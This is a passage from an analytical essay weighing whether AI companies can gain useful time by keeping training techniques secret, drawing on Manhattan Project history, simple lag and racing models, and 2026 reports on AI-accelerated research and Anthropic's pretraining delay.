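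The experts agreed that people were the main weakness, through carelessness as well as disloyalty. They disagreed about measures such as soundproof and shielded rooms. Most of those with an intelligence background considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or too expensive. They disagreed less about how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity than about whether the secrets justified that loss.

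### What secrecy costs

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the American bomb. He said scientists could have realised eighteen months earlier that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, but the people who held the two halves of the answer weren't allowed to talk to each other. Szilard fiercely opposed the system, and nobody can check his figure. If he was right, secrecy delayed the American bomb by about as long as some historians think spying sped up the Soviet one.

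Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying the policy of compartmentalization was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". Even Groves conceded in 1946 that it could stop a scientist from doing his best work, though he thought security mattered more.

The Manhattan Project built a bomb in three years despite dividing its staff into compartments. Quist argues that this was possible because the project had recruited most of the world's leading nuclear physicists outside Germany and the Soviet Union, so information could still reach the people best able to use it. AI companies lack that advantage because the leading researchers are spread across competitors. A company that compartmentalizes its staff further restricts information within a group that already excludes many of those researchers.

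Secrecy also leads people to repeat work that others have finished, and it leaves fewer experts to catch mistakes. Quist gives the example of the Royal Navy, which chose a system for aiming its guns in 1912–13 under such secrecy that it picked the worse of the designs on offer. Quist says this choice hurt the navy at Jutland, but British and German shells hit their targets about equally often in that battle, which weakens the example. The general point is still sound, and it applies to AI safety because outside researchers can't find a flaw in a training method they have never heard of.

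Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, reported that scientists were reluctant to join because they did not expect to be able to publish. The 1970 task force heard that secret laboratories were finding it harder to attract the best people. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, describe the same problem for a hypothetical government AI project. The policy researcher Dean Ball told them that top engineers ordered to live somewhere remote would join a startup instead. By some measures, nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might not pass a government background check.

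Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND frameworks, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most staff don't need to read the weights of the most advanced model. This is less reassuring for techniques, because researchers have to understand a method to improve it. Nevo and Brass-Gershovich accept in a later report that protecting insights would restrict daily work more broadly.

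The direct expense of secrecy is easier to measure. Quist reports that the American government and its contractors spent about $5.2 billion protecting classified information in the 2000 financial year. Quist also cites an estimate that security can account for up to half the cost of a secret development project. For the B-2 bomber, security's share of the cost was about 15 per cent.

### The case for openness

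Many of the scientists who built American weapons thought the country would be safer with fewer secrets, an approach they called "security by achievement". They argued that a country with strong laboratories and industry gains more than it loses when ideas circulate, because it can make better use of a published discovery than its rivals can. A 1946 report on wartime research said that enemy scientists had often discovered closely guarded techniques on their own, so secrecy had only slowed American production.

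The 1970 task force thought openness had helped American industry. It said the American lead in computers and microwave electronics had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and it doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. Some members would have preferred complete openness, even if the Soviet Union didn't reciprocate, but they settled for proposing to cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent, partly because officials could then guard the rest properly. One member quoted Niels Bohr's view that secrecy suits a closed society, while openness is one of an open society's strongest weapons.

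The argument depends on how far ahead one looks. In 1945, a committee led by the physicist Richard Tolman advised on what to declassify. It saw good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same policy would leave the country disastrously weaker after twenty years. The argument also depends on what rivals do. After a scientific conference in 1955, Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the Soviet Union learned everything the Americans knew and revealed nothing in return.

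Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights AI companies should share, and they expect the right answer to change as AI becomes more capable. A method that makes every model cheaper could help both medical researchers and weapon-makers.

### Why secrecy is hard to undo

Wellerstein argues in his history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*, that secrecy systems tend to perpetuate themselves. In a passage quoted in RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 11*, he defines such a system as "a bundle of thoughts, activities, and organizations" that decides who may know what. The organisations and habits remain after the original reason for secrecy has gone. An official may get into trouble for releasing the wrong document but usually won't for keeping a harmless one secret.

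Reviewing old secrets also takes a lot of skilled work. In 1988–89, staff at Oak Ridge went through 342 documents on gaseous diffusion, about two feet of shelf space. By Quist's figures, the reading and paperwork took around 150 hours, and the records office then had to do its own paperwork.

Presidents have tried to avoid the work of judging which documents should stay secret by setting time limits. In 1961 Kennedy ordered some classified documents to become public automatically after twelve years, and a later order set six years as the general rule. Managers exempted their documents because they had too few people competent to judge which ones still mattered, and Reagan's order of 1982 dropped the fixed limits. Information controlled by the Atomic Energy Commission never had a time limit.

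Governments can declassify records in bulk if they are willing to skip page-by-page review. In 1994 President Clinton ordered the release of certain records at the National Archives, and officials declassified about 40 million pages this way, at an average cost of less than a cent a page.

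## Whether secrecy can buy useful time

The argument for guarding training techniques needs five premises:

1. The technique makes a real difference to how capable a model is.
2. Rivals would not soon discover it for themselves.
3. The company that has it can keep it from spies, departing staff and customers who study the product.
4. Somebody will use the extra time well.
5. That time is worth more than the secrecy costs.

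All five conditions must hold for the same technique. OpenAI's reasoning method plainly mattered, but it was easy to spot in o1. A trick that cuts training costs by 5 per cent is easy to hide but makes little difference.

### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in June 2024. He thought American companies were about to find the methods that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In his view, they guarded these methods no better than an ordinary startup guards its code. He said thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets with hardly any background checks, and a Chinese company could hire any of them. He thought protecting techniques was more urgent than protecting model weights, because the models of 2024 would soon be outdated.

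He estimated that better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient each year, and the leading companies had stopped publishing them. A country that kept its techniques secret could therefore build up an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He guessed that export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese companies. He complained that the United States was accepting the expense of those controls while letting techniques of similar value leak.

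Aschenbrenner also argued that such secrets can be kept even if they are short enough to explain in a conversation. He pointed to trading firms that stay ahead even though their employees could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour. He thought only a few dozen people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough. The comparison is fair for leaks by staff, but it doesn't cover what outsiders might learn by using an AI company's model, since trading firms don't sell access to their strategies.

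Aschenbrenner forecast that without much better security, American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. What he feared has largely happened. He expected reinforcement learning to be one of the most important methods, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained that way about seven months after he wrote. The pseudonymous StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Aschenbrenner had expected a lead of years if the companies kept their secrets.

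One would also expect a short gap if hardly anything had leaked and rivals had worked out the methods themselves. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek stole the reasoning method, and the American agencies' accusations of September 2026 concerned distillation. The lack of evidence doesn't prove much, since historians needed some seventy years to identify one of the Los Alamos spies. So Aschenbrenner was right about how close China would be, but nobody has shown that leaks were the reason. Tighter security could have stopped a theft, but it couldn't have hidden what every customer could see by using o1.

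### How much a secret is worth

Many sceptics reject the first premise because they think compute decides who leads. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* discusses this in terms of the *scaling hypothesis*, the view that developers can reach transformative AI with current methods if they make the networks large enough. The closer this view is to the truth, the less a spy can gain by stealing secrets. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences at the frontier, which also supports the sceptics, though the data end in March 2025.

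Compute and technique multiply each other, however, so even a follower short of chips benefits from a better technique. The formula used earlier for a chip shortage puts a rough figure on the benefit. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a technique that multiplies the value of compute by *k* puts a rival without it behind by

12 × log *k* ÷ log 15 months.

| Gain in efficiency from the technique | Months behind without it | Months behind if progress were twice as fast |
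|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 times | 20.4 | 10.2 |

Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100 therefore corresponds to ten to twenty months. A technique that improves efficiency by 10 per cent is worth less than two weeks, but twelve of them together roughly triple efficiency. A company's whole collection of techniques can therefore be worth protecting even if hardly any of them is worth protecting on its own.

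The arithmetic also supports a lesson from the nuclear case. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on information and on materials may reinforce each other in AI, as they did for the bomb. Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium would have worked better if spies had not given the Soviet Union a design for a plutonium bomb, which suited its poor ore. Similarly, a stolen technique that triples efficiency cancels out a threefold shortage of chips. The simple lag model misses this effect because it treats learning and building as separate tasks and has the rival wait for the slower one, whereas learning such a technique also reduces the number of chips the rival needs to build.

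### How long it stays a secret

Some nuclear weapons secrets did hold. German physicists never corrected their error about graphite, and the Soviet Union took up to three years longer than the United States to find the principle of the hydrogen bomb. In each case only one serious rival was looking. A leading AI company has perhaps half a dozen, and a technique is likely to be rediscovered much sooner when more rivals are looking for it. Suppose a lone rival would need 36 months on average to discover a technique, with the same chance of success every month. If six equally good rivals search independently, the first of them finds it after six months on average.

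Leaks shorten that time further. The next table uses invented figures to show the average time before at least one rival has the technique, and what a company gains by halving the frequency of leaks.

| Average months until some rival rediscovers it | Months it stays exclusive if a leak takes 12 months on average | Months it stays exclusive if a leak takes 24 months on average | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
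| 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 36 | 9 | 14.4 | 5.4 |

Better security gains a company very little time when several rivals are about to make the same discovery, but much more when the discovery would not occur to them. Companies can't easily tell which situation they are in, as OpenAI's reported misjudgement about reasoning models suggests.

These months are also different from the months in the previous table. A secret that triples efficiency keeps a rival about five months behind. Guarding the secret for another 0.8 months keeps the rival five months behind for that much longer, but doesn't increase the lag.

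*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that AI spies will have more varied motives than the Communist spies at Los Alamos. Nationalism is still common, many programmers believe that software should be open, and money is more tempting in private companies, where a spy may risk a lawsuit rather than execution. Screening people by origin can backfire. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven accusations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

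According to the study, spies also probably can't transfer much *research taste*, the sense of which problems are worth working on. It cites a report that advanced doctoral students in computer science at Berkeley have much better taste than beginners, and professors better taste still. It is unknown whether the best AI company's researchers have much better taste than the second-best company's. If they do, the best company will keep part of its lead even if it guards its files badly.

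### Why a lead might make AI safer

The fourth premise, that somebody will use the time well, assumes that a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* relies on their model.

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe success.

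Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which is then also the value it can expect. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worth it whenever *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which works out as *s* > Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can choose without provoking the follower is therefore

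*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity (*e*) at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, so a disaster follows 80 per cent of the time. A lead of 0.3 cuts that to 40 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 removes the risk. A longer lead adds no further safety. Reducing enmity works as well as extending the lead, since halving *e* doubles the safety level a given lead allows.

Spying is harmful because it shortens the leader's lead and tends to increase enmity between rivals. In 1946 the discovery that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made governments less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that people worried about an AI catastrophe should oppose espionage even if they don't care which company wins.

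How much a few extra months help depends on how long it takes to be safe. In the model, perfect safety uses up one unit of lead. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose perfect safety takes two years. With *e* at 0.5, a leader six months ahead can reach a safety level of 0.5. If secrecy adds two months to the lead, that rises to 0.67. But if perfect safety takes ten years, the same two months raise it only from 0.10 to 0.13. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. On that view, even fairly successful secrecy could make almost no difference to safety.

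### A leader that doesn't know it leads

The formula applies only if both teams know who is ahead. When they don't, risk in the model is generally lower, because a team that can't see how close the race is has no reason to cut corners in response. Secrecy about progress can therefore reduce risk without lengthening either team's lead.

Outside the model, ignorance could easily have the opposite effect. A critic of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objected that a company surrounded by secretive rivals should cautiously assume they are at least level with it, and would then spend as little as possible on safety. American generals in the 1940s could at least count their own bombs and reactors, but an AI company can't see what its competitors are running internally. The paper's author replied that companies could hide their techniques and still show what their models can do. This seems workable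 for models on sale, which anyone can test, but rivals would have to take the company's word about unreleased ones. A company that demonstrates an impressive new ability also shows its rivals that the ability is possible.

The model has other limits. It treats the race as a single event in which only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas AI companies keep releasing new systems, and the company in second or fifth place could be the reckless one. It also assumes that the leader prefers safety to a bigger lead. A later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe finds that a longer lead could make a disaster more likely in some races, because a hostile team that is far behind may decide that abandoning safety is its only chance, although it would have been more careful in a close race. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* judges that the enmity that spying causes matters more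 than this effect.

History gives little reason to expect that a leader will use its time well. During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States enlarged its arsenal and failed to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union on controlling the weapons.

### What a month is worth when AI does the research

A month's lead is worth more when progress is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the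 benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Capability grows through both more compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments also grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

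When AI progress doubles in speed, a rival one month behind misses about as much progress as a rival two months behind did before. But any particular secret delays rivals by about half as many months, because general progress makes up for it sooner. Developers may be able to use AI to do more safety research in that time. Legislators and diplomats probably can't speed up their work to match, and a company that wants the highest level of security still needs time to construct buildings.

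The balance changes if the secret is how to speed up research. A leader advancing twice as fast as its rival gains another month of lead every month, measured at the rival's pace. Such a method would be well worth guarding. A thief who obtained the weights of an automated researcher could start the same process at once, and this is the theft Aschenbrenner feared most. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), treats the speed at which an advantage erodes as one of the things governments need to understand. It gives the hypothetical example of AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, which would fit a century of military science into a decade. A six-month lead would then equal five years of ordinary research. But that lead would last only if rivals didn't speed up too, and Amodei writes that the acceleration has begun across the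 industry.

### Evidence that readers can't see

In the METR study, Anthropic revealed its pace of progress but hid its methods. It gave the evaluators a great deal of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and state which ones relied on redacted evidence.

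This arrangement protects techniques fairly well, but outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust. Someone who sees only the public figures could reasonably believe the speed-up is 1.4 times rather than 2. Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to see the full report, and points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also withheld the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had read only the public version.

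The published conclusion may help rivals anyway. They now know that AI assistance can probably double a leading company's pace, and that experienced evaluators saw no obvious obstacle to going faster. This could help a competitor decide how much compute to give its own AI researchers, much as Soviet leaders learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. Anthropic's closest competitors were surely already trying to speed up their work with AI, so the conclusion is most useful to companies further behind.

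### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic offers one example of what a leader does with its time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other projects.

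The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland works for, put the decision into its model of AI progress and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 5 per cent of the six-week delay, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues, so in the simple lag model most of the run's delay is not on the critical path.

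A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. According to Lifland, applying the 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with a slightly older model during the wait.

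All these figures come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty around his longer-term estimates as high. They also measure only how much later a capability arrives. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of capabilities, they do more than eleven person-years of safety work, regardless of when the capability arrives. A short delay could be well worthwhile if a company uses it for work it would otherwise have skipped. It will become clear only after January whether Anthropic does so.

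### Time for one developer and time for the world

A delay at one company doesn't delay the whole world by the same amount. Suppose company A would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and company B in month 13. If A waits six weeks, B gets there first, and the world gains only one month. A also loses its lead, so it can't slow things down again by waiting.

Secrecy, by contrast, delays only the followers. If A guards its techniques well enough to slow both of them by two months, the capability still arrives in month 12. A then has three months before B catches up, which it can use to be careful or to get further ahead. The world gains that time only if A decides to wait. The open-weight model, however, arrives in month 20 instead of month 18, which gives everyone two more months to prepare for misuse, for example by repairing the software flaws the model could exploit. Secrecy is therefore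 better at delaying misuse by followers than at delaying an accident at the leading company.

Companies could delay advances at the frontier by slowing down together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Lifland would also include China, because he thinks the American lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary.

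Verification is hard to combine with secrecy. An inspector checking whether a company has slowed down needs to see its training runs and experiments, which reveal its techniques. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. The evaluators can then report their conclusions without publishing what they saw. However, a few more people would know the secrets, and a rival government would have to trust evaluators who can't show it their evidence.

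### Whether it is worth the cost

Strict secrecy slows research, puts off some recruits and keeps outside experts from finding mistakes. Aschenbrenner accepts that it might slow a company by 10 per cent, but argues that the country is better off keeping 90 per cent of the progress to itself than sharing all of it. Secrecy extends the lead only if it slows rivals by more than 10 per cent, which is plausible for techniques they wouldn't find on their own and doubtful for the rest. It also works only if all the leading American companies accept the same restrictions, since a company that does so alone will fall behind the others.

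Someone who wants AI to arrive more slowly would calculate the benefit differently. At 90 per cent of its former speed, company A would reach the dangerous capability in 13.3 months instead of 12. If secrecy had slowed B to month 15, the world would gain 1.3 months, all from the friction that A's managers see as a drawback.

But secrecy also leaves people outside the companies less time to respond. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November. Some of the delay was the time a careful study takes, but legislators still had to wait nearly four months to learn of a possible early warning.
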